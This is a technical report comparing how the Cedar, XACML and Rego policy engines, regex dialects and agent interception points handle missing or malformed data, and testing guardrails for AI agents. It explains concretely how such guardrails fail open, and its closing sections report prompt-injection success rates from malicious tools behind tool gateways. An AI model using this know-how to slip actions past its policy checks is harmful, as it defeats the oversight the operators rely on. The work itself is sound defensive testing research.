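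When `MustBePresent` is true, both versions of the Deny rule return Indeterminate. Internally, the decision point records this as Indeterminate{D}, an error in a rule that could have produced Deny but not Permit. Deny-overrides combines this with the Permit from the other rule to get Indeterminate{DP}, because the result could have been either Deny or Permit. The final response is Indeterminate, without the letters.

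| How the Deny rule tests the domain | MustBePresent | Decision | Deny-biased | Permit-biased | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on a list of outside domains | false | Permit | sends | sends | sends |
| not corp.example | false | Deny | stops | stops | stops |
| either test | true | Indeterminate | stops | sends | undefined |

Turning on `MustBePresent` can make a policy less safe, though a policy author might expect the opposite. If the enforcement point is permit-biased, turning it on for the "not corp.example" test means that an email that would have been denied is sent. With a deny-biased enforcement point, the setting makes the policy safer or at least does no harm.

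OASIS explains that the extra letters allow better treatment of errors. If the company keeps its permission and its prohibition in separate policies and combines them with deny-overrides, the effect of an error depends on the version of the algorithm. The version 1.0 algorithm for combining policies returns Deny if any policy is Indeterminate. The 3.0 algorithm of the same name returns Indeterminate if one policy is Indeterminate and another returns Permit. The standard still includes both algorithms, with different identifiers, and OASIS recommends the new one. A company with a permit-biased enforcement point that switched to the new algorithm would start sending emails that it used to stop.

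When the decision point returns Indeterminate, it can identify the missing attribute, here the domain, and the enforcement point may add it and resubmit the request. OASIS forbids the decision point from requesting an attribute that was already supplied, so that the exchange eventually ends. The Agent Control Standard's "defer" verdict needs similar rules.

The XACML standard is detailed, but Ramli, Nielson and Nielson argue in *The Logic of XACML* that its English prose makes it ambiguous, and they offer a mathematical definition instead. OASIS defines the combining algorithms in binding pseudo-code, accompanied by a non-binding English description. The standard has no pseudo-code for enforcement points, and its text about them is inconsistent. A non-binding security note requires every enforcement point to deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, but the binding definition of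 a permit-biased enforcement point requires it to allow access unless it receives an explicit Deny.

Another difficulty comes from obligations, which are operations that must accompany a decision, such as notifying the security team. A permit-biased enforcement point may deny access "only if it understands" the obligations attached to a Deny and can carry them out. On a literal reading, the enforcement point would let the email go if the Deny came with an unfamiliar obligation.

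### Rego: two wordings, two answers

In Rego, an expression that refers to missing data has no value, and Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* calls it undefined. If the recipient's domain is missing, even `input.recipient_domain != "corp.example"` is neither true nor false. A rule whose body is undefined produces no value unless the `default` keyword supplies one.

Here is a natural version of the email policy:

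```
package email

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.role == "employee"
  not external
}

external if input.recipient_domain != "corp.example"
```

When the domain is missing, the comparison is undefined, so `external` is undefined too. In Rego, `not` succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined. Both conditions for `allow` therefore hold, and the email goes out. The safe default of false has no effect, because `allow` already has a value.

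Now replace the last line with this one:

```
external if not input.recipient_domain == "corp.example"
```

The comparison is still undefined, but `not` turns it into a success, so `external` is true. Then `not external` fails, `allow` falls back to false, and the host blocks the email. The two versions give the same answer for every request that includes a domain, so an author could reasonably think them interchangeable, especially since the documentation describes `not` in its simplest use as equivalent to reversing the operator.

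A default on a function doesn't help either, because Rego evaluates the arguments before it calls the function, and an undefined argument stops the call. If an author gives `is_external` a default of true to cover unknown domains, the default won't apply when the domain is undefined.

In Rego, a missing value can disable a prohibition even when the decision doesn't depend on that value. In one of OPA's examples, a rule denies users in the wrong location and uses `sprintf` to build an error message that includes the username. If the username is missing, the message is undefined and the rule doesn't produce a denial. OPA now recommends a different way of building messages, which prints "<undefined>" in place of the missing value.

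Errors in built-in functions also become undefined by default. OPA does this so that invalid input to a function doesn't stop the entire policy. This is usually harmless in a rule that grants access. If a login token is malformed, for example, the rule can't confirm that the user is an administrator, so it doesn't grant access. But if a rule that denies access to contractors has to identify them from the token, the same error lets a contractor through.

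Operators can turn on strict mode, which makes errors in built-in functions halt the evaluation. The host then has no verdict and must either allow or block the request itself. Strict mode is available through OPA's server, command line and Go library, but not when OPA runs a policy compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format for programs. The same Rego file can therefore behave differently depending on which official method is used to run it. Strict mode also doesn't change how OPA handles the missing domain, because a missing field is not an error in a built-in function.

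Rego has no general rule that prohibitions override permissions, so the policy author has to write that in, as `not external` does above. Suppose the author writes one rule that sets `decision` to "allow" for employees and another that sets it to "deny" for outside recipients. An employee's email to an outsider satisfies both rules, and OPA returns an error because `decision` can't have two values. A default value doesn't prevent this error. The author can set the order of the rules with the keyword `else`, which OPA's documentation suggests for policies ported from systems where order matters.

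### Moving a policy between languages

| | Cedar | XACML 3.0 | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matches | Deny | usually NotApplicable, and the enforcement point decides | undefined, or the author's default |
| Rules conflict | forbid wins | the policy names a combining algorithm | the author's logic decides, or evaluation ends in an error |
| An attribute is missing | error, unless the policy checks with `has` | empty collection or Indeterminate | undefined |
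| Evaluation fails | the engine skips the policy | Indeterminate, which the combining algorithm handles | undefined, or a halt in strict mode |

Translating the email rule line by line can easily reverse its effect when the recipient's domain is missing. In Cedar, the author might forbid the email `unless { context.recipientDomain == "corp.example" }`. The closest Rego is the version with `not` and `==`, which looks like the same test. But if the domain is missing, Cedar skips the prohibition and allows the email, while Rego blocks it.

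Values of the wrong type need the same care. Suppose the count checked against the Policy Engine draft's token limit arrives as the text "5000". A Cedar policy that forbids counts above 4,096 produces a type error, so the engine skips the policy. In XACML, a reference to an integer attribute matches only attributes labelled as integers. If the host labels the count as text, the decision point treats the count as missing, and `MustBePresent` again determines the result.

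Engines that share Cedar's syntax may still give a policy different meanings. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service that uses Cedar conditions and returns "deny" if no permit applies or if a forbid overrides the permit "under the configured evaluation priority". This wording suggests that a permit can sometimes override a forbid, which is impossible in Cedar itself. A company that uses forbid policies as guardrails would need to check this setting before moving them to the service.

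XACML can exactly reproduce Cedar's way of combining policies. All the prohibitions go in one policy with permit-unless-deny, all the permissions go in another with deny-unless-permit, and deny-overrides combines the two. XACML then skips any prohibition or permission that produces an error, as Cedar does, and returns Permit if and only if some permission holds and no prohibition does.

Translating from XACML to Cedar is harder. Cedar has no Indeterminate, so a policy can't request the missing domain, although a host could look for the error in the response and work out what to fetch. Cedar also has no order or priority among policies. In XACML, a first-applicable list can let the legal department write to outside lawyers and then forbid everyone else to send mail outside the company. In Cedar, the author must write the exception into the forbid policy. Only the team that owns that policy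 can add the exception, as AWS intended.

Some Rego policies have no Cedar equivalent. A Rego rule can call a web service during evaluation, while Cedar policies have no side effects or general loops. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes these limits as a trade-off for speed and for tools that can prove whether two sets of Cedar policies allow the same requests. These tools can compare a rewritten Cedar policy with the original, but they can't check a translation from Rego. To move a rule that calls a web service to Cedar, the host has to fetch the data first and pass it in, and a failed fetch then becomes another missing attribute.

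Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Engines*, put OPA and Cedar behind adapters with a shared definition of a small payment policy. They warn that interchangeable engines may still handle errors differently. Their own system passed a final review based on 72 prepared scenarios, but a later review found that it could still admit a payment request with a required field removed. The program that decided admission and the reference program used to check it had the same defect.

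For the email rule, the company can avoid most of these differences by writing a narrow permission that lets employees send email to corp.example and having the engine deny everything else. If the domain is missing, Cedar finds no satisfied permit policy and returns Deny. Rego falls back to a default of false. XACML with deny-unless-permit returns Deny under both settings of `MustBePresent`, and all three kinds of enforcement point stop the email. But a narrow permission doesn't limit a broader one, so if another team later adds a policy that lets managers use every tool, the managers' agents can email anyone. To prevent this, the company has to keep the prohibition and state in it what should happen when the domain is missing.

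## Experiments that run one rule on several deterministic engines

The definitions of Cedar, XACML and Rego show that engines can disagree about the email rule, but not how often engines disagree in practice. Measuring that requires running the same rule on several engines and comparing the answers. The experiments below use deterministic engines, so a person can trace every disagreement to its cause. The largest experiment tested a component that guardrails rely on rather than a complete policy engine.

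### Patterns that change meaning between languages

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern for matching text. Guardrails use regexes to recognise text such as card numbers, file paths and access keys. Most programming languages support regexes with similar notation, but no common standard defines what the notation means.

In *Why Aren't Regular Expressions a Lingua Franca?* (2021, first presented in 2019), Davis, Michael and colleagues collected 537,806 different regexes from 193,524 software projects in eight languages. They used five programs to generate test strings, a median of 2,410 per regex, then ran each regex on its strings in every language that accepted it. For 15.4% of the regexes, at least two languages behaved differently on at least one string. Some of these differences were only in which part of the text matched. A guardrail usually needs to know only whether the text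 matched, and that result differed between languages for 8.1% of the regexes.

| Pattern | Meaning in some languages | Meaning in others |
|---|---|---|
| `\A` | start of the text (Java, PHP, Python, Ruby, Perl) | the letter A (JavaScript) |
| `^` | start of the text (the other seven) | start of any line (Ruby) |
| `\h` | a space or tab (Java, PHP, Perl) | a hexadecimal digit (Ruby), the letter h (JavaScript, Python) |
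| `[[:digit:]]` | a digit (PHP, Ruby, Go, Perl, Rust) | a set made of the characters listed (JavaScript, Java, Python) |

Suppose a rule blocks every tool whose name matches `\Adelete_`. It blocks `delete_resource` in Python, but in JavaScript the pattern matches the literal text "Adelete_", so the deletion goes through without any error. Similarly, a rule that uses `[[:digit:]]{16}` to detect card numbers works in Go but misses them in Python. If a policy specification lets rules contain regexes and each library uses its own language's engine, the same rule can give different results in different libraries.

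More than half of the unusual behaviors that Davis and colleagues identified were missing from the language's manual, so a developer could learn about them only by testing. The researchers also found cases where one language behaved differently from the others and from what its own manual described. Developers have confirmed bugs in the regex engines of JavaScript, Python, Ruby and Rust.

The 15.4% is the share of regexes for which at least one string out of thousands exposed a difference, not the chance that a given check goes wrong. Most everyday inputs may never expose one. The study also used default settings and language versions that are now old, such as Python 3.5. The share of regexes that don't carry over could be higher, because the generated strings can't have exposed every difference.

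About 10% of the regexes were also much slower in the worst case in some languages than in others. Go and Rust use a method whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. In JavaScript, Java, Python and Ruby, the time can grow exponentially for certain patterns. Someone who controls the text can exploit this to stall a check, and the outcome then depends on whether the host fails open or closed. A rule author who moves a pattern from Rust to JavaScript therefore risks stalled checks as well as wrong matches.

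Without a standard, comparing engines is a poor way to find bugs, because many disagreements are just differences of dialect. In *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines*, Çakar, Lee and Davis (2026) surveyed 22 regex engines and found that users had reported 82% of the known bugs. They propose metamorphic testing instead, which compares an engine with itself. For example, if `*` means "repeated any number of times", then `(R*)*` should match exactly the same texts as `R*` for any pattern `R`. An engine that gives different answers for the two forms has a bug, whatever its dialect. The researchers have compiled 16 such relations.

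Policy engines allow similar checks. For instance, a Cedar engine must return the same decision whatever order the policies are in, and a tester can check this without a second engine. But a consistent engine can still use a different dialect from the one the policy's author intended.

### A public record of failed tests

Unlike regexes, JSON Schema has a specification with an official test suite. It is a language for describing the structure of data in JSON, a common text format. A schema can require `token_count` to be a number, which would catch the text "5000" before it reached a policy engine.

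The JSON Schema tests are written in JSON, so a program in any language can run them. They cover six versions of the specification, but the maintainers put less effort into adding tests for the two oldest, so passing all the tests for either one is weaker evidence of conformance. The maintainers particularly want tests based on bugs found in real implementations.

A tool called Bowtie runs the suite on many implementations at once, sending each the same schema and data through a common protocol and collecting the results. It supported 12 implementations in nine languages at launch, according to JSON Schema's *Introducing: Bowtie*. Bowtie's documentation now lists 24, and a public report shows which tests each one fails. A buyer can check whether a failure matters for a planned use, which is far more helpful than a list of conforming products like the one on Microsoft's conformance page.

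Bowtie can also compare implementations with each other instead of with the suite. This differential testing works for any input, including a company's own schemas.

### Voting between XACML engines

XACML has long had a conformance suite. An early version, OASIS's *XACML 1.1 Committee Specification Conformance Tests*, separated mandatory functions from optional ones. In a 2008 mailing-list thread, OASIS's *XACML 2.0 Conformance Tests Questions*, Oleg Gryb reported that the version 2.0 suite had helped him find and fix "a great many bugs" in an engine called XACMLight.

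Gryb (2008) also questioned some of the mandatory tests. One worry was that if "Permit" on a request naming several subjects means that all of them may have access, somebody could add a hundred more subjects to the request and get them access too.

In 2008 Li, Hwang and Xie proposed a way to test XACML engines when the expected responses aren't known. The tester sends each request to several engines and treats the most common decision as correct. In *An automated model-based test oracle for access control systems*, Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues (2018) considered this effective but demanding, because it requires running several engines. They built XACMET, a program that works out the possible paths through a policy and predicts the decision for each request.

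One experiment compared XACMET with the majority vote of three XACML engines: Sun, Herasaf and Balana. XACMET matched the majority on all of the more than 430 requests. It also gave the expected answer on all 98 requests selected from the conformance suite.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. Bertolino and colleagues don't report how often the three engines disagreed with each other, which matters most for portability. XACMET also has no Indeterminate result, and the researchers left out conformance tests that involve one. They used only 10% of the tests of functions and 17% of the tests of combining algorithms. One would expect XACML engines to have trouble with errors and combining algorithms.

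Voting is also less reliable if the engines share code. WSO2 built Balana on Sun's code, so a fault in that code can make Balana and Sun's engine give the same wrong answer. The two then outvote Herasaf, and the tester records the wrong answer as correct.

### Cedar's engine against its own model

The Cedar team wrote its engine's logic twice, once in Rust for production and once as a much shorter model in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. The team's test program sends randomly generated policies, data and requests to both. Disselkoen and colleagues ran each test for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs.

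Random testing found 21 bugs. Comparing the Rust version with the model found ten of them. Tests on the Rust code alone, such as printing a policy, reading it back in and checking that it had not changed, found the other eleven.

Four of the ten disagreements concerned internet addresses. For example, the Rust version accepted addresses containing octal (base eight) numbers, while the model rejected them. Two more were mismatched function names, such as `lt` in one version and `lessThan` in the other, and three concerned how the validator checks policies. The last concerned the length of a piece of text, which the two versions measured in different units. The word "naïve" has five letters but takes up six bytes in the usual encoding, so a rule that limits message length could give different verdicts. The team eventually dropped the length function from the language.

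Most of these are questions about data. Tests that combined several simple policies, and so exercised the rule that a forbid overrides a permit, found no disagreement. If other policy languages are similar, a conformance suite should probably have more cases for addresses, text and numbers than for how permits and forbids combine.

The model was not always right either. It rejected "::", a valid way to write the all-zeros IPv6 address. A tester who trusted the model without question would have introduced a bug by changing the engine to reject that address too.

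Random testing also missed at least nine bugs. One was an error in the Rust version's `in` operator, which policies use to check whether a user belongs to a group. No generated input happened to reveal it. Some of the others required badly formed policies, which the generators never produced. The proofs revealed four more bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. The millions of inputs were also less varied than their number suggests. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were simply "true" or "false". The team then added another generator, which cut the share to 9.7%.

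### Rego engines and their missing functions

Open Policy Agent has published test cases that builders of other Rego engines can run. Microsoft maintains two such engines, one in Rust and one in C++. The Rust engine, Regorus, passes every test from Open Policy Agent 1.2.0 that is not specific to a built-in function. The C++ engine is available to Rust programs through the package regorust, which tracks version 1.18.1 and documents the same result for that engine.

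So a shared suite can get separately written engines to agree on the core of a language. But the developers worked towards these tests, so a perfect score doesn't measure how often the engines would agree on other policies.

The gaps are in the built-in functions. The Regorus documentation lists 24 groups of tests that the engine does not fully pass because it lacks functions, including those that check signed login tokens and find overlaps between ranges of network addresses. The C++ engine lacks the whole family of network functions and the function that calls a web service. Its time functions depend on the compiler available on each platform, so a rule that allows payments only during office hours could work on one machine but not on another running the same engine.

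Regorus deliberately omits cryptographic functions and leaves users who need them to add their own as extensions. Regorus 0.2.6 had several groups of cryptographic tests on its list of passes, but they are absent from the list for Regorus 0.9.0. Automatic checks don't necessarily catch such a change. The script in Microsoft's *regorus 0.1.1* that checks for lost conformance runs only the groups on the passing list, so it reports when one of them starts to fail but not when somebody removes one from the list.

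The problem also exists within Open Policy Agent. When it compiles a policy to WebAssembly, it leaves out some built-in functions, which the host has to supply. Two hosts can then run the same compiled policy with different code for the same function. Open Policy Agent's own test results don't cover that code, so a claim that an engine "passes the Rego tests" should list the functions it covers.

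### Two agent systems from 2026

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) tested agreement between versions of a policy written for agents. The paper's system, C-Trace, monitors an agent's messages and tool calls for violations of four principles in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The agent must have consent, use data only for declared purposes, use no more data than it needs, and not disclose anything about a person who has asked for erasure.

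The researchers wrote the policy three times. A Python version does the blocking, a Rego version lets auditors check records afterwards, and a third version is in temporal logic, which can express conditions on the order of events. They compared the versions on recorded runs of four agents, for shopping, air travel, medicine and banking. The Python and Rego versions agreed on 720 of 720 runs (640 attempted attacks and 80 ordinary conversations). The Python and temporal-logic versions agreed on 400 of 400.

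The comparison was strict, because two versions agreed on a run only if they found the same violations at the same events. But C-Trace does the hardest part before any version runs, labeling each event with the kinds of data it contains and the purposes it serves. Every version reads those labels. In a separate test, Kahani and colleagues deleted data labels at random before the Python monitor read them. The monitor missed up to 12% of the actual violations when the chance of deletion was 10%, and up to 60% when it was 50%. The three versions would presumably still have agreed with one another, since they would all have received the same bad labels.

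*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) describes a system that picks among possible ways of carrying out an agent's task and rules out those that break a policy. Using existing policies from outside makes the test harder. Chernov translated them into Brain API's rule format and compared the system's verdicts with those of the original sources.

The first source was a library of policies for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The library includes sample cases with expected verdicts. Brain API's original rule format could express only 3 of the 49 policies, because most of them set a condition on every item in a list. An extension raised that to 28. The prototype then matched 37 of 42 expected verdicts, and all five failures involved exemptions. Chernov extended the format again and reached 42 of 42. The score of 37 is more informative, because Chernov reached 42 only after seeing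 the failures and changing the engine to remove them.

Cedar, the second source, exposed a serious defect before the prototype had evaluated any requests. Cedar denies anything that no policy permits, but Brain API allowed anything that no rule prohibited, so Cedar's permit policies would have had no effect. After fixing this, Chernov tested all 81 combinations of user, action and resource in a streaming service example, and the prototype agreed with the Cedar command-line tool on 78.

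Cedar denied 71 of those requests, so a program that denied everything would have scored 71 out of 81. Brain API allowed seven of the ten requests that Cedar allowed. It wrongly denied the other three because they depended on time-limited permissions that its format couldn't express.

Chernov describes these errors as conservative, and in this example they were. But the direction of an error depends on what the translator leaves out. An engine denies too much if it is missing a permit policy and allows too much if it is missing a forbid policy. Only 8 of the 35 policy conditions in the Cedar examples fit Brain API's format, so a different example could easily have produced dangerous errors.

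### Why agreement was so high, and what it leaves open

An operator who moves a policy between two vendors' engines should not expect C-Trace's perfect score. One team wrote all of C-Trace's versions and could settle each ambiguity once for all of them, which two vendors reading section 5.3 of Microsoft's Policy Engine draft separately cannot do. Even a single team can make mistakes, as Cedar's disagreement over text length shows, but finding them took a very large number of random inputs. C-Trace's 720 runs came from four agents and four kinds of attack, so many of the runs must have exercised the same few lines of policy.

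The policies were also small. C-Trace has four principles, and Brain API's scores cover only what its format could express. The comparison leaves out features that a translator can't express, and engines are likely to differ most on those features.

The inputs were also tidy, since every version in C-Trace got the same labelled events and Chernov built the Cedar requests from the example's own data. Neither comparison was designed to test a number that arrives as text or a missing recipient field, which are the cases where the specifications and languages give different results. The regex study used patterns from thousands of unrelated projects and engines from eight separate communities, which is closer to what real policy authors face, and it found far more disagreement.

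Versions that share no code can still share a misreading of the rule. If a team takes "recipient" to mean only the address in an email's "To" field, its Python, Rego and temporal-logic versions all allow an email with an outsider in the "CC" field, and the score is still 720 out of 720.

C-Trace may contain a real case of this. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR, but not their own policy, and asked it to judge 251 violations that their fixed test procedure had identified. The model agreed in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% of those about consent. The researchers attribute the gap to genuine ambiguity about when an agent that reuses a support channel needs consent. They could well be right, but the judge was GPT-4o mini, the same small model that ran the agents, and it is not a reliable authority on European law. Still, all three versions implement the same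 reading of the consent rule, so their agreement is no evidence that a court or regulator would read it that way.

Expected answers from outside the team help with this, as the five failures over exemptions show. But when those answers come from a reference engine, they reproduce whatever that engine does, as Chernov acknowledges. A new engine that copied Cedar's treatment of errors exactly would send the email with the missing domain, and the comparison would count that as correct.

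## Experiments that enforce one policy at several points in an agent system

C-Trace and Brain API compared separate engines on ready-made requests. In a real deployment, a host first has to turn the agent's action into a request, and different hosts may do this in different places. Shaw's November 2026 study of Oathpost measures whether one policy keeps the same meaning after that step. All four of Oathpost's interception points query the same decision point, so if they treat an action differently, the likely cause is the code at the interception point, which Shaw calls the front end.

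### One decision point, four front ends

Oathpost's front ends are a wrapper in the agent's code, a gateway for tools, a network proxy and a hook for a coding agent. For every call, the decision point evaluates all the rules for the agent's role. It writes an audit record, then returns "pass", "fail" or "not applicable" for each rule and an overall decision to allow or deny the call.

Shaw sent test cases through every front end and compared the outcomes with those of the code wrapper, the baseline. The comparison covered the decision, the risk level, the verdict on each rule and any changes to the arguments. The audit log also had to contain exactly one matching record for each call.

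A recorder on the connection to the decision point captured each request and reply, and a stand-in for the tool recorded whether it ran, so the tests did not rely on the front end's own reports. For the email rule, a test would check that the decision point received customer@example.com, that the recipient rule failed, that the stand-in mailer never ran and that the log recorded the denial.

The suite that ships with Oathpost supplied 186 cases, which can include the answer their author intended. Shaw generated another 1,360 from inputs that software often reads in different ways, such as odd spellings of network addresses, look-alike characters and values of the wrong type. The generated cases have no expected answer and pass if all the front ends and both of Oathpost's engines agree. Six of the 1,546 cases could run only on the engines, leaving 1,540 for the front ends.

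### Agreement where a front end could carry the case

Each run on the full set produced 1,865 comparisons with the baseline: 345 for the gateway, 1,173 for the proxy and 347 for the hook. None showed a difference, and three runs gave identical results. The exception was five generated cases on which the hook produced no decision, because a check that runs before the decision point used different rules for which numbers are valid.

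Much of this agreement follows from the design. Shaw also sent all 1,540 requests with only the interception-point label changed, and the answers stayed the same. A decision point that ignores this label will give the same answer to the same request, so the 1,865 comparisons mainly test whether the front ends build the same request and act on the reply in the same way. But an operator who buys a gateway from one vendor and a hook from another also has two decision points, and their engines may behave differently.

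### Cases that a front end could not carry

The suite did not compare most of the 1,540 cases at the gateway or the hook. It reports a case as "not expressible" when it can't present the case through a front end without changing the question. It gives a reason for each such result and never counts it as agreement.

| Outcome on the full set | Tool gateway | Network proxy | Coding-agent hook |
|---|---|---|---|
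| Same outcome as the code wrapper | 345 | 1,173 | 347 |
| Not expressible because of the product | 317 | 367 | 331 |
| Not expressible because of the test adapter | 878 | 0 | 857 |
| No decision | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 1,540 | 1,540 | 1,540 |

The product limits come from what each front end can transmit. For example, none of the three can pass on a login credential's expiry time, so a rule about expired credentials lacks the data it needs. Some of these limits are desirable. The proxy determines a destination's network address itself rather than accepting the caller's claim, so it can't transmit a test case that contains such a claim.

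The other limits come from the test adapters, the test code that feeds cases into a front end. Shaw's adapter for the gateway doesn't set destination rules for individual tools, though the gateway supports them. The adapter for the hook presents every tool as a generic one and never uses the coding agent's own file and web tools, from which the hook can work out a path or a host. A better adapter could test many of these 1,735 cases, but nobody knows yet whether the front ends would agree on them. Shaw decided which limits came from the product and which from the adapter by reading the source code, without running those paths.

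The agreement is narrower than the totals suggest. Of the 859 cases about destinations, the proxy carried 831, but the gateway and the hook carried only three each. About three quarters of the successful comparisons at the gateway and the hook concern limits on arguments. The hook's 77% depends on the mix of cases, including 784 generated cases about destinations, so it doesn't estimate the share of real calls that the hook would fail to check. The gateway and the hook each missed about half of the packaged cases.

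### An allow-list with no destination to check

Reporting a gap during testing does not close it at runtime. Suppose a policy lets a role contact only hosts on an allow-list, and the operator enforces it at a gateway without destination rules. The gateway's request includes the tool's name and arguments but no destination, so the decision point marks the allow-list rule "not applicable" and allows the call if no other rule fails.

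This behavior is defensible because many tools, such as a calculator, have no network destination, and a rule that failed whenever the destination was missing would block them all. But the decision point can't distinguish a tool without a destination from a front end that left the destination out. XACML's `MustBePresent` setting at least lets a policy author require the value.

Two of Oathpost's packaged cases require this outcome, and the wrapper, gateway and hook all produce it, so the suite records that they agree even though the allow-list controls nothing. An auditor can find the problem afterwards because the log lists the rule as not applicable. Shaw proposes a deployment-time check that lists the interception points where each rule can take effect, which seems much better than discovering the problem from the log.

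*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a proxy that can govern only what a tool's connector exposes as typed data, so the policy can't cover a field that the connector omits. An existing tool server needs either a new declaration of its fields or an added layer that supplies one. Someone has to keep that layer consistent with what the server returns.

### Faults that leave the verdict unchanged

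To find out what the suite could detect, Shaw injected ten types of fault, such as forwarding a denied call or dropping its arguments, into every call of one front end at a time. The suite detected the fault in all 2,660 combinations of case and fault where the fault could have changed something observable. It raised no alarm in a control run without faults.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the faults came from the suite's own self-test, and six of the ten types corrupt a field that the suite compares directly. The suite was almost guaranteed to detect those six types, which account for 1,836 of the 2,660 combinations.

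Dropped arguments affected 217 cases, but comparing outcomes with the baseline exposed only 120 of them. In the other 97, the missing argument didn't affect the policy decision, so the outcome stayed the same. The suite detected those losses only by comparing the recorded request with what the caller had supplied. When the proxy dropped destinations, comparing outcomes exposed 46 of 131 cases, while comparing requests exposed all of them.

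Faults like these can stay hidden for a long time. A hook might drop the CC line of every email while the policy checks only the main address. All the verdicts are right until the organisation adds a rule about the CC line, which never takes effect at the hook. A tester who compares requests can find the fault before anyone writes that rule.

Shaw also used mutation testing, making one small change at a time to the front ends' source code and running the suite on each altered copy, or mutant. The suite detected 76 of the 149 mutants. Most of those failed visibly, because the decision point rejected their requests or gave no decision. Eight were detected only by comparing the evidence. The other 73 mutants passed, many of them because the change was harmless or affected code that the adapters never run.

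At least one of the surviving mutants points to a real gap. It stopped reporting whose authority the agent was acting under, yet passed all the packaged cases at the gateway and the proxy. Every packaged case that sets the field for this information also involves delegation from one party to another, which the tests couldn't carry through those two front ends, so the field went untested there. Some generated cases set the field without delegation, and those caught the fault.

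### Errors that two engines share

Oathpost's two engines, one in Python and one in Rego, must agree before the decision point returns a decision. Shaw tested this safeguard with 350 mutants of the engines and their shared helper code, and 343 of the mutants gave a result.

| Strongest sign of the change | Mutants | Share of the 343 |
|---|---|---|
| The two engines disagreed on at least one case | 228 | 66% |
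| An engine stopped with an error, or the policy would not compile | 17 | 5% |
| Only a change to the arguments differed | 7 | 2% |
| Only a written expectation failed | 5 | 1% |
| No case showed anything | 86 | 25% |

Running two engines catches many faults, but 17 of the 228 mutants caused a disagreement on only one of the 1,539 cases in this test. Shaw describes these disagreements as failing closed, since the decision point withholds its answer. The agent's call may still go through, however, because Oathpost fails open by default.

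The live safeguard compares only which rules fail in each engine, so it misses the seven mutants that affect only changes to the arguments. If one engine returns an instruction to remove an access key and the other does not, Oathpost still returns a decision, and the key may stay in the message. The test suite detected these mutants because it also compares the changes.

The five mutants that only a written expectation caught were all common-mode faults. Another 38 mutants of the shared code passed every test, though some may be harmless.

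Removing the shared code would not solve the whole problem. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by different people often fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which wrote 48 programs from one specification in three programming languages. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group of errors came from an ambiguity in the specification.

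A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and a vote easily removes an outlier like that. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419. A vendor who has a coding agent write a second policy engine will probably catch many isolated slips, but should not count on catching a shared misreading of the specification.

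### Lessons for a test suite

Generated and handwritten cases were good at different things. The packaged cases caught 243 of the engine mutants, and adding 1,360 generated cases raised the total by only six. But the generated cases found the one real defect in a front end. When resources are limited, testers should therefore use generated inputs mainly on the front ends, including any checks that run before the decision point, and concentrate human effort on writing expected answers for the engines. Ideally, people who did not build the engines would write those answers.

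"Not expressible" can be a valid result, but a vendor could also claim it to avoid failing a case that its gateway mishandles. To prevent this, the specification would have to list the facts that each kind of interception point must transmit, much as the Agent Control Standard lists six mandatory hooks. A gateway that can't transmit a listed fact would then fail. For facts outside the list, the published result should give the reason and identify the rules that can't take effect.

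The suite also needs testing with deliberate faults, preferably from a list that somebody else wrote. Shaw designed and built Oathpost and produced the test suite, the generated cases, the faults and the analysis, so the tests can show only that the suite finds the faults Shaw thought of. The cases were synthetic requests against a policy written for the experiments, with no real coding agent attached to the hook. Outsiders can recompute the figures from the published data, but they can't repeat the experiments until Oathpost's source code is released. The methods seem likely to carry over to other products, though the rate of agreement may not.

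### Tool results that change on the way back

Oathpost's tests follow a call on its way to the tool. The tool's result can also change on its way back, which matters to any rule that runs after the call. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (Patodiya, 2026) tested four Python integrations, from OpenAI, LangChain, Google and Microsoft, with 18 prepared tool results that were all valid messages under the Model Context Protocol. In 13 of the 14 main cases, at least one integration preserved the required information and another did not. Only Google's preserved everything the tests required.

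In one of the extra stress cases, the structured part of the result contained "deny" while the text contained "allow". A program that read the text passed on to the model got "allow" with OpenAI's default settings and "deny" with a documented option switched on. LangChain's corresponding option exposed both answers, so the program could detect the conflict. A guardrail that relies on such a result could reverse its decision because of a setting in the agent framework.

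The number of differences that matter depends on the software that reads the result. OpenAI's integration failed 21 checks on content such as images and linked files, but 18 of those failures disappear if the software treats a missing optional field the same as an empty one. A guardrail may not be able to treat them the same, because policy languages can give a different verdict when a field is missing than when it is empty.

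Patodiya also checked the tests by introducing 12 faults. The checker missed one, a swap of the text in two attached files, because it did not compare that text. Fixing the checker revealed two more differences between the integrations, raising the total from 11 to 13. The test cases are few, artificial and specific to particular versions, so the total does not show how often real applications lose information.

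### Gateways that change what the agent proposes

A gateway can affect safety before any policy applies, because it determines which tool descriptions the model reads. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares seven gateways. Four list every available tool for the model, and three make it search for the tools it needs. The main experiments used 450 ordinary and adversarial tasks.

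With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents completed 87.2% of ordinary tasks when given full tool lists and 85.1% when they had to search for tools. Attacks hidden in tools or in the agent's surroundings succeeded 47.2% of the time with full lists and 30.9% with search. The difference in attack success came almost entirely from malicious tools, which are less likely to reach the model when it has to search.

With the weaker GPT-5.1, the search gateways had a even lower rate of successful attacks relative to the others (19.6% against 60.5%), but their agents now completed only 47.5% of ordinary tasks, against 75.3% for the others. Behind one gateway, the agent completed only 23.3% of tasks, and the low rate of successful attacks there mostly reflects how little the agent could do at all. Each experiment ran once, so small differences between individual products may be due to chance.

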